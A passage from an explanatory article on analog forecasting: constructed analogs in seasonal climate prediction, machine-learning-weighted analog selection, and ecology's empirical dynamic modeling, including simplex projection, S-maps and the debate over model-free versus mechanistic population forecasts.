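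The center also applied the method to soil moisture. Wet soil cools the air above it by evaporation, and the moisture may fall as rain somewhere downwind. Local statistics cannot capture the effect on rain downwind, but a method that matches a whole map might. *Performance and analysis of the constructed analogue method* (Van den Dool, Huang and Fan, 2003) evaluated forecasts for 1981 to 2001. The center had issued these in real time since 1998 and reconstructed them for the earlier years. The method matched soil moisture at 102 locations in the contiguous United States, calculated from rainfall and temperature because few direct measurements exist.

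Forecasts of soil moisture one month ahead had a correlation of about 0.6 with the calculated values. Evaporation forecasts did equally well in summer but reached only 0.2 to 0.3 in the colder half of the year. Temperature forecasts reached 0.2 to 0.3 in many months. Rainfall forecasts barely reached 0.1, though the correlation was positive in every month and season. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation, so the hoped-for link to rain downwind was of almost no practical use.

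### Why a constructed analog is a regression

Tippett and DelSole showed in *Constructed Analogs and Linear Regression* (2013) that the standard versions of the method give exactly the same forecasts as linear regression. To see why, let X be a table with one column for each past year and one row for each predictor, and let Y be the row of outcomes. If there are more years than predictors, many sets of weights reproduce the present state x exactly. A natural choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is

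α = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹x, so that forecast = Yα = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹x.

Linear regression estimates the coefficients B = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ from the past years and then multiplies them by x, which gives the same expression. In the example with two sea temperatures, a regression fitted to the two past years also gives 1.2.

Because constructed analogs are equivalent to regression, they share its weaknesses. With many predictors they overfit, meaning that they fit accidents of the past record that will not recur. Tippett and DelSole showed this for Niño 3.4, where adding predictors produced forecasts that swung widely and had little skill. Two versions of the method correspond to ridge regression and principal component regression, which are standard remedies for overfitting. Unlike ordinary analog forecasting, a constructed analog weights every year on record, including years very unlike the present, so it can represent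 only a straight-line relation between present and future.

Analog forecasting is simpler than climate models, which solve the nonlinear equations of the atmosphere and ocean, but it was long competitive with them for seasonal forecasts. In 2005 the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction gave staff an award for a new climate model. According to the citation, numerical seasonal forecasts had matched empirical ones for the first time.

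In *Conclusion*, Van den Dool conjectures that the climate models of the time gained no advantage in seasonal forecasting from their nonlinear equations because they had skill in too few degrees of freedom. A system needs at least three before its components can exchange energy in a nonlinear way, and he estimated that the models had skill in only one, perhaps two. An empirical method can handle about three with about 50 years of observations.

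### Searching climate simulations

Searching simulations instead of observations also avoids a problem with conventional seasonal forecasts, which start a model from observed conditions. The model's climate differs from the real one, so the simulation starts out of balance and drifts toward the model's typical conditions. An analog from an existing simulation avoids this problem because it is a state the model can produce.

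In 2018 Hui Ding and colleagues at NOAA compared the two approaches using four climate models that US forecasters already ran operationally. For each month from December 1981 to November 2009, they took the observed sea surface temperature and sea surface height across the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans. Height indicates how much heat the upper ocean holds, and leaving it out made the forecasts substantially worse. They compared each month's maps with those from the same calendar month in every year of a long simulation and kept the 15 closest matches. They used what happened next in the simulation as the forecast, so they didn't need to run the model again.

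For Niño 3.4 six months ahead, the analogs were significantly better than the conventional forecasts with two of the models and equally good with the other two. Across the whole region, the conventional forecasts were slightly better. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and observed temperature maps six months ahead.

| Climate model | Years of simulation searched | Analogs | Conventional forecasts |
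|---|---|---|---|
| CM2.1 | 4,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| CM2.5 FLOR | 700 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| CCSM4 | 1,100 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| CESM1 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The analogs did better along the equator and the South American coast, and worse in much of the western Pacific and the Indian Ocean. Part of the trouble was that CM2.1 ran with preindustrial greenhouse gas levels. Its climate differed so much from that of the late twentieth century that no simulated state matched observed temperatures in both the eastern and western Pacific.

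The longest simulation did not give the best results, because extra length adds little after the first few centuries. When the team varied the library within CM2.1 from 50 to 3,800 years, most of the improvement came from the first 500. Tropical sea temperatures have few effective degrees of freedom, probably around ten, so finding good matches takes a much shorter library than it does for the atmosphere. The team found nearly the same skill when they matched only the 10 to 20 leading patterns.

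They also tested van den Dool's idea that seasonal prediction is mostly linear. They searched for states opposite to each observed one and reversed the sign of what followed. If the ocean responds linearly, a cold event with its sign reversed should forecast a warm event as well as an ordinary analog does. The reversed forecasts were nearly as good in most of the region, but not in the far eastern Pacific, where ordinary analogs captured something that a linear regression would miss.

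Seasonal forecasts usually extend about six months, and forecasts for the next several years typically come out only once a year. Acosta Navarro, Aranyossy and colleagues (2025), in *Seamless seasonal to multi-annual predictions of temperature and Standardized Precipitation Index*, used analogs to cover both ranges. Their library held 10,579 simulated years, covering 1960 to 2030, from 149 simulations by 19 climate models. To make a forecast, they compared the latest monthly map of global sea surface temperature with the same month in every simulated year. They took the best match from each simulation for temperature and the best five for rainfall. An analog may come from a cooler or warmer decade than the present, so for temperature they replaced the analog's warming trend with the average trend of all the simulations.

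Three months ahead, the analogs were generally less accurate for temperature than SEAS5, ECMWF's operational seasonal forecasting system, although the differences over land were mostly not statistically significant. For the next one or two years, they performed about as well as EC-Earth3, a climate model that forecasters start from observations once a year. For four-year averages of temperature and rainfall, they did worse than EC-Earth3 when both started in November. Their four-year temperature forecasts also had larger errors than a plain average of all the simulations without matching.

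The clearest advantage of analogs was that they need so little computing that a new forecast can come out every month. For global temperature from July to the following June, an analog forecast started in June had a correlation of 0.74 with observations, after removing the part due to greenhouse gases and other outside influences. A forecast from EC-Earth3, a conventional climate model, started the previous November, had a correlation of 0.26. Most of that difference came from the analog forecast's seven months of newer data. When both started in November, their results for the following calendar year were very similar. Averaging many analogs also helped. Acosta Navarro and colleagues averaged at least 149, compared with 25 runs of each conventional system, and found that using fewer analogs reduced skill.

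### Letting a neural network choose what to match

Ding's team chose analogs by matching conditions in the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans, while Acosta Navarro and colleagues found that matching the whole globe worked better for their forecasts. A neural network can learn how much weight to give each location for a particular forecasting problem. When Landsberg and colleagues forecast Midwestern temperatures, the learned weights outperformed matching the Midwest alone by a wider margin when the forecast was further from average. Forecasters can see how extreme a forecast is when they make it, so they know when to rely on it more. In forecasts of winter winds high over the North Atlantic, surface temperature mattered more for choosing analogs than the winds themselves one or two months earlier.

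In *Multi-Year-to-Decadal Temperature Prediction using a Machine Learning Model-Analog Framework*, Fernandez and Barnes (2025) forecast annual temperatures one to ten years ahead in five regions, including the western United States and the Amazon. They used the 30 closest analogs from a library of more than 100,000 simulated years from 29 climate models. The table gives average skill relative to a 30-year climatology, for target years between 1931 and 2023.

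| How the forecast was made | Skill of the distribution (CRPS) | Skill of the average (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Analogs, learned weights | 0.128 | 0.256 |
| Analogs, whole globe equally | 0.107 | 0.251 |
| Analogs, target region only | 0.087 | 0.152 |
| All simulations, no matching | −0.221 | 0.337 |

Matching only the target region gave the poorest analog forecasts. Matching a small area is enough for a 12-hour forecast, but over several years, conditions elsewhere, especially in the oceans, affect the region being forecast. The learned weights spread more widely around the globe as the lead time grew.

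For the average forecast, learned weights were barely better than matching the whole globe, and the plain average of all simulations was better than either because it captured the warming trend well. The analogs did better on the range of outcomes, because the full set of simulations spread much too widely and selecting analogs narrowed it. For 1994 to 2018, the analogs had similar skill overall to 70 conventional runs of four climate models. They were better for the western United States and the Amazon beyond the first year, and worse for the African Great Lakes.

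In *Using Deep Learning to Identify Initial Error Sensitivity for Interpretable ENSO Forecasts*, Toride, Newman and colleagues (2024) trained a network that produces a new map of weights for each starting state, instead of using one fixed map for all of them. The network takes in sea temperatures, sea surface heights and winds. Much like Landsberg and colleagues, they trained it on how far apart simulated states were 3 to 12 months later.

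In tests on 1,300 simulated years excluded from training, the weights reduced the error of equatorial Pacific temperature forecasts by 10 percent at lead times of 9 to 12 months. At one to two months, the forecasts were worse than without weights because the network had shifted weight away from the equatorial Pacific itself. With one average map of weights for every state, only about 40 percent of the longer-range improvement remained.

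The team also built a neural network of nearly the same design that forecast the temperatures directly, without analogs. In forecasts started in January, it was better than the analog method at three and six months and about as good at nine and twelve. But it forecasts only the variable it was trained on, while a forecaster with analogs can look up anything else the simulation recorded. The analogs chosen for sea temperature also improved rainfall forecasts a year ahead in several regions, including the southeastern United States in winter.

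With real observations from 1987 to 2020, skill rose for many starting months but fell for forecasts started from August to October. Toride and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned features of the simulated ocean that the real one lacks. The forecasts' spread also became narrower and less reliable, since the training did not reward an accurate spread.

### What forecasters use analogs for now

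Forecasters also use analogs to correct and refine the output of other models. A common task is downscaling, which means estimating local conditions from a coarse simulation. Pierce and colleagues (2014) list several methods based on constructed analogs among the downscaling methods widely used over the western United States. These methods match the simulated coarse map with a weighted combination of coarse maps from past days, then apply the same weights to detailed maps from those days. The lead time is zero, so the analogs have no time to diverge.

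*A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) uses analogs to add detail to coarse simulations of heat waves around Paris that exceed anything on record. The library is 8,000 summers of detailed weather from a machine-learning model that imitates a regional climate model. The researchers keep the summers with similarly intense heat in Paris, choose the one whose map is most like the coarse simulation, and use its detailed version. They could not easily apply the machine-learning model directly, because it was not trained on output from the coarse model and needed variables that nobody had saved.

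Analogs can also provide the variety in an ensemble. *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling* (2026) describes a system that adds regional detail to ECMWF's global forecasts. The system compares the current global forecast with 1,000 past cases, takes the 64 most similar and draws 20 of them at random. For each of the 20, a neural network turns the local correction from that past date into a correction for the present. The random draw is the only source of difference among the 20 results.

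In space weather, analogs can help estimate how wrong a model's forecast is likely to be. The method in *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios* searches for past times when recent observations, recent forecasts and the upcoming forecast all resembled today's, then uses what happened next to estimate the model's error. It grew out of conversations with forecasters at NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center about how they judge a model's current performance. The method is a form of analog ensemble, which turns the outcomes of similar past forecasts into probabilities. The *WISE documentation* (2017) from UCAR, a US consortium for atmospheric research, lists wind power, air quality and tropical cyclones among the applications of analog methods.

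Researchers also use similarity search without making a forecast. *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for Weather and Climate Data* (2026) presents a tool that lets a user select a known storm and retrieve similar ones from an archive. The tool compares features extracted by an image-recognition network rather than raw temperatures or pressures.

The direct comparisons described here between analogs and climate models or neural networks are all for forecasts a month or more ahead. For daily weather, recent proposals combine analogs with machine-learned models. The survey *Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Weather Prediction* (2025) suggests, as future work, that such models could retrieve similar past weather while computing a forecast and use it to refine the result.

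## Why did ecologists adopt the method, and how does their version work?

A weather map holds thousands of measurements, too many for any archive to contain a good match, while an ecologist may have only one count a year of a single species. Food, predators, disease and temperature all affect that count, but often nobody has recorded them. Munch, Brias and colleagues add in *Frequently asked questions about nonlinear dynamics and empirical dynamic modelling* (2019) that two species can affect each other without any visible correlation, because the effect changes with the rest of the ecosystem.

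The records are also short. Hsieh, Anderson and Sugihara (2008), in *Extending Nonlinear Analysis to Short Ecological Time Series*, used the longest ocean survey in the northeastern Pacific, which ran from 1951 to 2002 with a gap from 1967 to 1983. They judged even this record barely long enough to analyze one species at a time.

Ecologists usually write down an equation for population growth and fit it to the data, but they seldom know the right equation. Edwards and colleagues note that a slight change in the parameters of even a simple one-species equation can make it behave quite differently, and that small changes in an equation's form can alter its predictions drastically. Munch and colleagues showed that using the wrong equation can also hide chaos. They simulated 4,000 communities of up to 50 interacting species, of which 1,168 were chaotic, and fitted the Ricker model, a standard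 one-species growth equation, to each species. The Ricker model becomes chaotic when its growth rate exceeds about 2.65, but no fitted rate exceeded 1, so an ecologist relying on these fits would have wrongly concluded that none of the communities was chaotic.

Analog forecasting does not require choosing an equation. McDermott, Wikle and Millspaugh (2017), in *A Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Analog Forecasting Model for Count Data*, describe it as appealing for processes that follow a deterministic law that nobody has specified. But it still needs a description of the present state, and a single count describes that state poorly.

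### How past values stand in for missing variables

In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that the recent history of one variable can take the place of variables that nobody measured. Munch and colleagues explain why with the example of a species that lives at two sites and migrates between them, but that ecologists count at only one site.

For example, suppose a species lives at two sites, A and B, where the adults die after breeding and a fifth of the young at each site move to the other. From last year's count at A and the species' growth rule, an ecologist works out that A produced 100 young, of which 80 stayed. This year's count at A is 90, so 10 animals came from B. They are a fifth of B's young, so B produced 50 and kept 40. The ecologist can add the 20 that arrived from A and conclude that B now has 60 animals, without counting any there.

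An analog forecaster needs neither this calculation nor the growth rule. Two successive counts at A determine the count at B, so years with similar pairs of counts at A also had similar numbers at B. The population at A should therefore change in a similar way after those years. In Munch and colleagues' simulation of such a species, forecasts from pairs of counts were substantially better than forecasts from single counts, up to eight steps ahead.

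The general version uses embedding vectors. For a variable x recorded at regular intervals, the embedding vector at time t is

v(t) = (x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ), …, x(t − (E − 1)τ)).

E, the embedding dimension, is the number of values in the vector, and τ is the time between successive values, often a single step. If the system's attractor has dimension d and E is greater than 2d, in nearly all cases each embedding vector corresponds to exactly one state on the attractor. Nearby vectors correspond to nearby states, so an analog of the vector is also an analog of the whole system's state.

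The attractor's dimension can be much smaller than the number of variables. If a food web of 50 species repeats a regular cycle, its attractor is a closed loop with dimension 1, and three values are enough. So the best E does not show how many species matter. The threshold of 2d is also higher than many systems need. For example, the chaotic Ricker model has an attractor of dimension 1, but its current population alone determines the next one.

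Takens assumed a system that has already settled onto its attractor and has no randomness, outside influences or changes in its rules. No ecosystem meets these conditions exactly. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to systems with random disturbances and to systems that respond to outside influences. If temperature is one of those influences, for example, the vector should include past temperatures as well.

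Munch and colleagues tested how much randomness affects forecasts, using a simulated population of juveniles and adults in which births, survival and maturation all depended on chance. They forecast the number of adults from a 100-step record of adult counts alone, and compared these forecasts with the best possible ones, which used the true model and both age groups. The two sets of forecasts explained nearly the same share of the variation. When the population was stable, neither explained much, because most of the change from one step to the next was random.

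Short records and errors in the counts cause more trouble. As a rough rule, the largest E a record can support is the square root of its length, or about seven for a 50-year record. Munch and colleagues cite a study of 135 fishery series in which more than 90 percent had an estimated E below seven. These low values may result as much from short records as from simple ecosystems.

Infrequent sampling also hides the pattern. If the population at each step is a quadratic function of the population one step earlier, it is a polynomial of degree 32 in the population five steps earlier. Ecologists who sampled only every fifth step would probably conclude that the changes were random.

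### Simplex projection

George Sugihara and Robert May turned embedding into a forecasting method for ecologists in 1990. Their method, simplex projection, works as follows:

1. Choose a value of E and turn the record into embedding vectors.
2. Make an ordinary analog forecast for each held-out case from its E + 1 nearest past vectors, with more weight on the closer ones.
3. Compute the correlation between the forecasts and what happened.
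4. Try other values of E, and use the one with the highest correlation to forecast from the present.

The number is E + 1 because enclosing a point in E dimensions takes at least that many points: two on a line, three in a plane and four in ordinary space. The shape with these points as its corners is a simplex, which gave the method its name.

Suppose the yearly counts of a fish, in thousands, are 9, 6, 3, 1, 5, 8, 5, 2, 3, 7, 8, 4, 2 and 5, and the forecaster wants to predict the next one. With E = 1, the state is the latest count, 5. Its two nearest neighbors are years 5 and 7, when the count was also 5. The count rose to 8 after year 5 and fell to 2 after year 7, so the forecast is the average of 8 and 2, which is 5.

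With E = 2, the state is the latest count and the one before it, (5, 2), and the forecaster needs three neighbors. The table shows these neighbors, with year 7 for comparison.

| Year | Embedding vector | Distance from (5, 2) | Next count | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, 1) | 1.00 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 9 | (3, 2) | 2.00 | 7 | 0.22 |
| 10 | (7, 3) | 2.24 | 8 | 0.18 |
| 7 | (5, 8) | 6.00 | 2 | 0 |

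The weights again come from exp(−d/d_min), scaled to add up to one, which gives a forecast of 7.8. Adding the previous count distinguishes year 5, when the population was rising, from year 7, when it was falling.

Sugihara and May used the first half of each record as the library and forecast the second half. With short records, ecologists more often hold out one case at a time and search the rest. For the simulated salmon of Edwards and colleagues, the correlation was 0.70 at E = 2, peaked at E = 3 and then declined. If the correlation keeps rising with E, the system probably has too many degrees of freedom to forecast this way. A larger E also shrinks the library, because each vector uses more of the record. In a 50-year record of yearly changes, a test forecast can usually draw on 44 past states if E is 2, but only 32 if E is 8.

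Forecasters often work with the change from one step to the next, which removes simple trends and keeps forecasts from scoring well just because successive values are similar. An average of past changes always lies within the range of the changes on record, but adding it to the current population can give a negative number. With their best value of E, Edwards and colleagues forecast a salmon population of about minus 1,700. They suggest replacing negative forecasts with the smallest population on record, or using the logarithm of the population from the start.

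### Telling chaos from measurement error

Sugihara and May wanted to forecast populations and to learn why they fluctuate irregularly. The fluctuations might come from chaos, or from a regular cycle obscured by errors in the data. Lorenz had used analogs to measure how fast similar states of the atmosphere diverge, and Sugihara and May applied related reasoning to the accuracy of their forecasts.

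Measurement error affects forecasts for next month and next year equally. If a regular cycle has variance S and the errors have variance M, even a perfect forecast of the cycle has a correlation of only √(S/(S + M)) with the observations. If S and M are equal, the correlation is 0.71 at every lead time. But in a chaotic system, similar states move apart, so the correlation falls as the lead time grows.

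Sugihara and May applied the test to monthly measles and chickenpox cases in New York City and to marine phytoplankton. For measles, forecast skill fell with lead time, and they concluded that the epidemics were chaotic. For chickenpox, skill stayed about the same, as expected for a seasonal cycle with random errors. The plankton data were weekly counts of diatoms, single-celled algae, collected at the end of Scripps Pier in California from 1929 to 1939. Skill again fell with lead time, and they interpreted the record as a mixture of chaos and sampling error. In a later talk, *Machine Learning approaches in Ecological Forecasting*, Deyle reported that the diatom forecasts had significant skill for up to two weeks. Forecasts from a linear method had a correlation of 0.13 with the observed changes.

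The test's weakness is that forecast skill can also fall with lead time in a series without chaos. Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, made this objection about correlated noise, in which each random value resembles the ones before it. Suppose each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus a random shock. The best possible forecast has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome one step ahead, 0.64 two steps ahead and 0.51 three steps ahead. If the forecaster predicts changes instead, as Sugihara and May did, the correlations drop to 0.32, 0.25 and 0.20, but fall at the same proportional rate.

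Tsonis and Elsner proposed looking at how forecast error grows with lead time. In a chaotic system, small errors double at equal intervals. In a random fractal sequence, a type of correlated noise, errors grow as a power of the lead time. In a random walk, the simplest example, the typical error is proportional to the square root of the lead time, so it doubles between steps one and four and doubles again by step 16. A chaotic error that also doubled between steps one and four would be 32 times its size at step one by step 16, unless it had leveled off.

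This remedy works only if forecasts stay useful over many steps, and ecological forecasts seldom do. Forecasts of weekly diatom counts stay useful for only two weeks, which is too short to tell the two curves apart. The remedy also works only for noise that follows a power law, and the noise in the example with the factor of 0.8 does not.

Later work cast doubt on the original diagnosis of chaos in measles. Sugihara and May, with Bryan Grenfell, soon reported chaos in the records of individual British cities but a noisy two-year cycle for the country as a whole. *Measles as a case study in nonlinear forecasting and chaos* found that epidemics in England and Wales before vaccination were relatively predictable and mostly came every two years, while those in New York came at a mixture of one-, two- and three-year intervals. *Dynamics of measles epidemics* concluded that the two-year cycle in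 large cities was highly stable and that changing birth rates caused its irregularities.

Ellner and Turchin (1995), in *Chaos in a Noisy World*, argued that a strict division between chaos and randomness is misleading in ecology, because real populations experience both. They asked whether a system amplifies or dampens random disturbances. Edwards and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of a global database of single-species records that found chaos was not rare in nature.

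Simplex projection does not depend on the outcome of this debate. A forecaster can use it on any system that returns to similar states, and can judge it by how accurate its forecasts are.

### The S-map

Simplex projection uses only a few neighbors and averages them. In 1994 Sugihara introduced the S-map, which uses every vector in the library and fits a regression. For a state with E values, the forecast is

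forecast = c₀ + c₁x(t) + c₂x(t − τ) + … + c_E x(t − (E − 1)τ).

The forecaster chooses the coefficients c by least squares, as in ordinary regression, but gives past states more weight if they are closer to the present one:

weight = exp(−θd/d̄),

where d is the distance from the present state, d̄ is the average distance and θ sets how local the regression is. If θ is 0, every past state counts equally, and the S-map is an ordinary linear regression on past values. In the fish example, this gives a forecast of 7.3. If θ is 2, year 5 has a weight of 0.62 and year 7 has 0.06, so the regression depends mostly on years like the present. The forecaster repeats the calculation for each new state, so the coefficients change as the system moves.

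Comparing forecasts at different values of θ tests for nonlinearity. If a positive θ forecasts held-out data significantly better than θ = 0, the system responds differently in different states. Hsieh and colleagues found that the best θ was 0 for simulated linear noise and 6 for a simulated community of five competing species. For the community, raising θ from 0 to 6 increased the correlation from 0.69 to 0.96.

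When the state includes several species, each S-map coefficient estimates how much a small change in one species would alter the forecast for another at that moment, so ecologists interpret it as the strength of an interaction. Outside biology, *Niche Dynamics in Complex Online Community Ecosystems* (2025) used S-maps to estimate competition and mutual benefit among 8,806 Reddit communities from their weekly numbers of contributors.

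### Empirical dynamic modeling

Ecologists now call simplex projection, the S-map and related methods empirical dynamic modeling, or EDM. *Empirical Dynamic Modeling*, a guide to the widely used software package rEDM, lists three other EDM methods. Multivariate embedding combines several measured variables in one state, and multiview embedding combines many such states. Convergent cross mapping tests whether one variable affects another. If temperature drives a fish population, the population's history contains traces of past temperatures, so researchers look for years with similar population histories and check whether the temperatures in those years were also similar.

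Supporters of EDM disagree with the common description of it as non-mechanistic. Munch and colleagues argue that the mechanisms act whether or not anyone writes equations for them, and that EDM treats the attractor in the data as the fundamental description of the system.

The method appeals partly because users can see where a forecast comes from. *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* presents a web tool that shows the past moments behind each forecast and what followed them. Deyle similarly argues that the coefficients of S-maps show the interactions almost directly, whereas interactions are hard to extract from a random forest, a common machine-learning method.

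EDM still needs more data than many ecologists have. *Multifaceted effects of variable biotic interactions on population stability* gives the original requirement as at least 35 to 40 consecutive observations. The most important factor is how often the system returns to similar states. Munch and colleagues report that EDM explained more than half of the variation in recruitment (the number of young fish joining the population) in several species when the record was ten times as long as the fish's age at maturity. They expect difficulty with species such as rockfish, whose lifespans can exceed the length of the record.

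Ecologists can work around short records by pooling similar species. Hsieh and colleagues rescaled the records of 23 groups of coastal fish from the Pacific survey and joined them end to end, discarding any embedding vector that crossed a join. When they analyzed the groups separately, S-map forecasts had an average correlation of 0.10, and a linear model did no better than chance. With the pooled record, the S-map reached 0.60 and a linear model 0.54, so nearly all the improvement came from the additional data. The nonlinear method added a small but statistically significant gain.

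Pooling works only if the species follow similar dynamics. When Hsieh and colleagues added open-ocean fish, the nonlinear method's advantage was no longer significant. They also showed that mixing two kinds of linear series can make the combined record look nonlinear, because the S-map gives more weight to the kind that resembles the case it is forecasting. In simulations of the five competing species, pooling could recover the nonlinear pattern from about 20 observations per species, but not reliably from fewer.

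### Uses in fisheries and plankton research

Fisheries scientists have applied EDM to cod, salmon, tuna, menhaden, sardine and anchovy, often to predict recruitment. Edwards and colleagues think EDM could be useful in management that considers the whole ecosystem, because a forecaster can add data on predators or water temperature without deciding in advance how they affect the fish.

*Identifying and assessing nonlinear drivers of capelin and Atlantic cod population dynamics* shows a recent version of the procedure. The researchers used simplex projection to choose E from one to five, and S-maps to choose θ. They used convergent cross mapping to find which other variables influenced the two fish populations, and compared each result with 1,000 runs on randomized data. The best E was four for cod and one for capelin, but they used two for capelin so that they could include another variable.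 Using two changed the correlation by only 0.034.

Plankton suit the method better than most fish do, because many generations fit into a short record. At Scripps Pier, where the 1990 diatom data came from, researchers have measured chlorophyll, an indicator of algae, systematically since 1983. Deyle describes forecasts of algal blooms there, made from about 2,600 samples. Linear analysis had given little support to any explanation of the blooms. The team averaged forecasts from many combinations of variables, because no single combination included everything that mattered.

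Deyle also described a problem with forecasting further ahead by feeding each short-term forecast back in as the next state. Each step averages several outcomes, so the forecasts drift toward the middle. In one simulation, values exceeded a threshold about 10 percent of the time, but after 50 steps the forecasts never did. Adding randomness by subsampling the data corrected the bias.

Deyle and colleagues forecast oxygen levels near the bottom of Lake Geneva, which fall when algae die and decompose. S-maps did substantially better than a linear method, and their coefficients suggested that algae reduced oxygen more strongly when phosphorus was low. The team then built a hybrid model that used physical equations for the movement of water and heat, and EDM for the biology.

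Recent studies use larger sets of variables. *Biotic interactions shape the realized niche of toxic cyanobacteria* modeled the growth of four types of cyanobacteria with 23 explanatory variables, of which 10 were physical, chemical or meteorological and 13 were plankton densities. That is far more than a nearest-neighbor search can normally handle, so the researchers used a version of the S-map that combines distances from many smaller sets of variables and restrains the coefficients. *Seasonal trophic controls drive population variability in a foundational marine copepod* applied convergent cross mapping to the spring and fall abundance of a small crustacean and to its predators.

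Laboratory experiments can produce long, regular records, which are rare in nature. Limberger, Daugaard and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts*, kept 30 communities of single-celled organisms for 41 weeks and sampled them on 123 dates. They varied the number of species, kept the light constant for some communities and gradually dimmed it for others, then made data-driven forecasts of abundance, biomass and oxygen. They found mixed evidence that the number of species affected how well they could forecast.

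Reviews now discuss uses of the method well beyond fish and plankton. *Microbiome assembly statistics toward ecosystem-scale insights, forecasting, and management* presents simplex projection and S-maps as ways to forecast microbial communities. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* calls EDM an increasingly common way to study whether species whose numbers never settle down can persist together. Methods for sharing information between records have also developed. *Assessing direct effects of insect change on insectivore populations* used a probabilistic version of EDM that estimates how similar the dynamics are at different British sites, and compared forecasts of insect-eating animals with and without insect data.

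## Does it forecast populations better than models with equations?

Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) concluded in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* that analog forecasting, which doesn't require ecologists to choose an equation, can predict populations better than the correct equations. They generated artificial records from four sets of population equations, so they knew which equations were correct, and added seven laboratory records of flour beetles. They fitted the correct equations to each record and compared the forecasts with those of simple methods that use no population equations. Over short lead times, the most accurate method was analog forecasting from embedding vectors, which they call state-space reconstruction, even though it used the record of only one variable from systems that had several.

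The equations forecast worse because their parameters, constants such as a growth rate, had to be estimated from data. Perretti and colleagues estimated them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard algorithm that moves at random among possible parameter values, staying mostly near those that best explain the data. On the simulated records, it often settled on values far from the true ones, so the fitted equations gave poor forecasts and a false picture of how the populations worked.

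### How the right equation can lose

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, a letter to the journal that had published the experiment, repeated its simplest simulation to find out what had gone wrong. It uses the logistic equation,

N(t+1) = r · N(t) · (1 − N(t)/K),

where N is the population, r is the growth rate and K is the size at which crowding cuts the next generation to zero. With r = 3.7 and K = 1, the population is chaotic. Random disturbances changed it by about half a percent at each step, and the counts were typically wrong by about 20 percent. The first 50 counts served to estimate the parameters and the next 50 steps to test the forecasts.

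Forecast error was the root-mean-square error at each lead time divided by the standard deviation of the population, so always predicting the average gives an error of 1. Each test forecast started from the true population, which nobody knows in practice, so forecasts in the field should have larger errors.

At r = 3.7, small differences double about every two steps on average. The table shows two populations that obey the same equation, without disturbances, but start 3 percent apart.

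| Step | Population starting at 0.30 | Population starting at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

After eight steps, the correct equation can no longer predict the population's size. It produces fluctuations of the right size at the wrong times, so its error score at long lead times is about 1.41, for the same reason that persistence does worse than climatology. A wrong equation that settles at the average does better, with a score of 1.

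A procedure that fits an equation to 50 counts in a row therefore tends to select the wrong one. It estimates a growth rate too low for chaos and overestimates the counting error, because it treats fluctuations that the equation no longer produces as counting error.

### Fitting the record in short pieces

Hartig and Dormann took their remedy from a 2004 paper by Pisarenko and Sornette. They cut the 50 counts into ten pieces of five and estimated a separate starting population for each piece, using the same r and K for all ten. A small difference in starting population grows only about fourfold over the four steps of a piece, whereas over 49 steps it would grow about 30-million-fold if the size of the population did not limit it.

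Hartig and Dormann simulated 50 records and fitted each one both ways. The original procedure again gave growth rates that were too low. Fitting in pieces gave nearly unbiased estimates, and its forecasts were only slightly worse than those made with the true parameters. At short lead times, these forecasts also had smaller errors than those Perretti and colleagues had published for their mechanism-free methods. In a second set of simulations, Hartig and Dormann varied r between 3.2 and 3.9. The original procedure's estimates became inaccurate as soon as r passed about 3.57, where the logistic equation becomes chaotic.

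The reversal is convincing for the logistic equation, but Hartig and Dormann tested only that system out of the four. They expected the other three to behave the same way because they thought the cause was the same. They also compared their errors with published values instead of running the mechanism-free methods on their own records. The remedy has a theoretical drawback too, since it treats the pieces as unconnected when the end of each one determines the start of the next.

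### When the equation is only nearly right

Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *The "true model" myth*, accepted that the new procedure can give reasonable estimates for the logistic equation. They objected that ecologists never know the true equation in the first place, so the useful question is how well a slightly wrong one forecasts. To test this, they generated records from the theta-logistic equation,

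N(t+1) = r · N(t) · (1 − (N(t)/K)^θ),

with r = 1.8 and θ = 4, and fitted the ordinary logistic equation to them by Hartig and Dormann's method. The two equations are identical when θ is 1.

Under the logistic equation, the next population is largest when the current one is half of K. With θ = 4, it is largest when the current one is 67 percent of K. Changing r and K stretches the logistic curve but leaves its peak at half of K, so no choice of parameters reproduces the true curve.

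Perretti and colleagues left out counting error to make the equations easier to fit, and by the usual checks the fitting algorithm appeared to have worked. But the fitted equations were consistently stable, while the true dynamics were often chaotic. Analog forecasts had substantially smaller errors than forecasts from the fitted equations.

The claim in the reply differs from the one in the 2013 title. Mechanism-free forecasting's advantage over the correct equation depended, at least for the logistic case, on fitting the equation with a method that handles chaos badly. But mechanism-free forecasting still does better than a nearly correct equation when the better fitting method is used. This second result is more useful because ecologists almost always work with equations that are not exactly correct. However, it rests on a single simulated example in which the nearly correct equation differs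 markedly in shape from the correct one, and it does not show how wrong an equation has to be before analogs beat it.

### Flour beetles, where the equations are good

Flour beetles are one of the few animals for which ecologists have well-tested population equations. The adults and larvae eat the young, which keeps the numbers fluctuating. In *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues used 21 laboratory records, each with 41 counts of larvae, pupae and adults taken every two weeks. They added random errors of 20 percent to imitate field surveys, fitted the equations to the first 32 counts and forecast the other nine.

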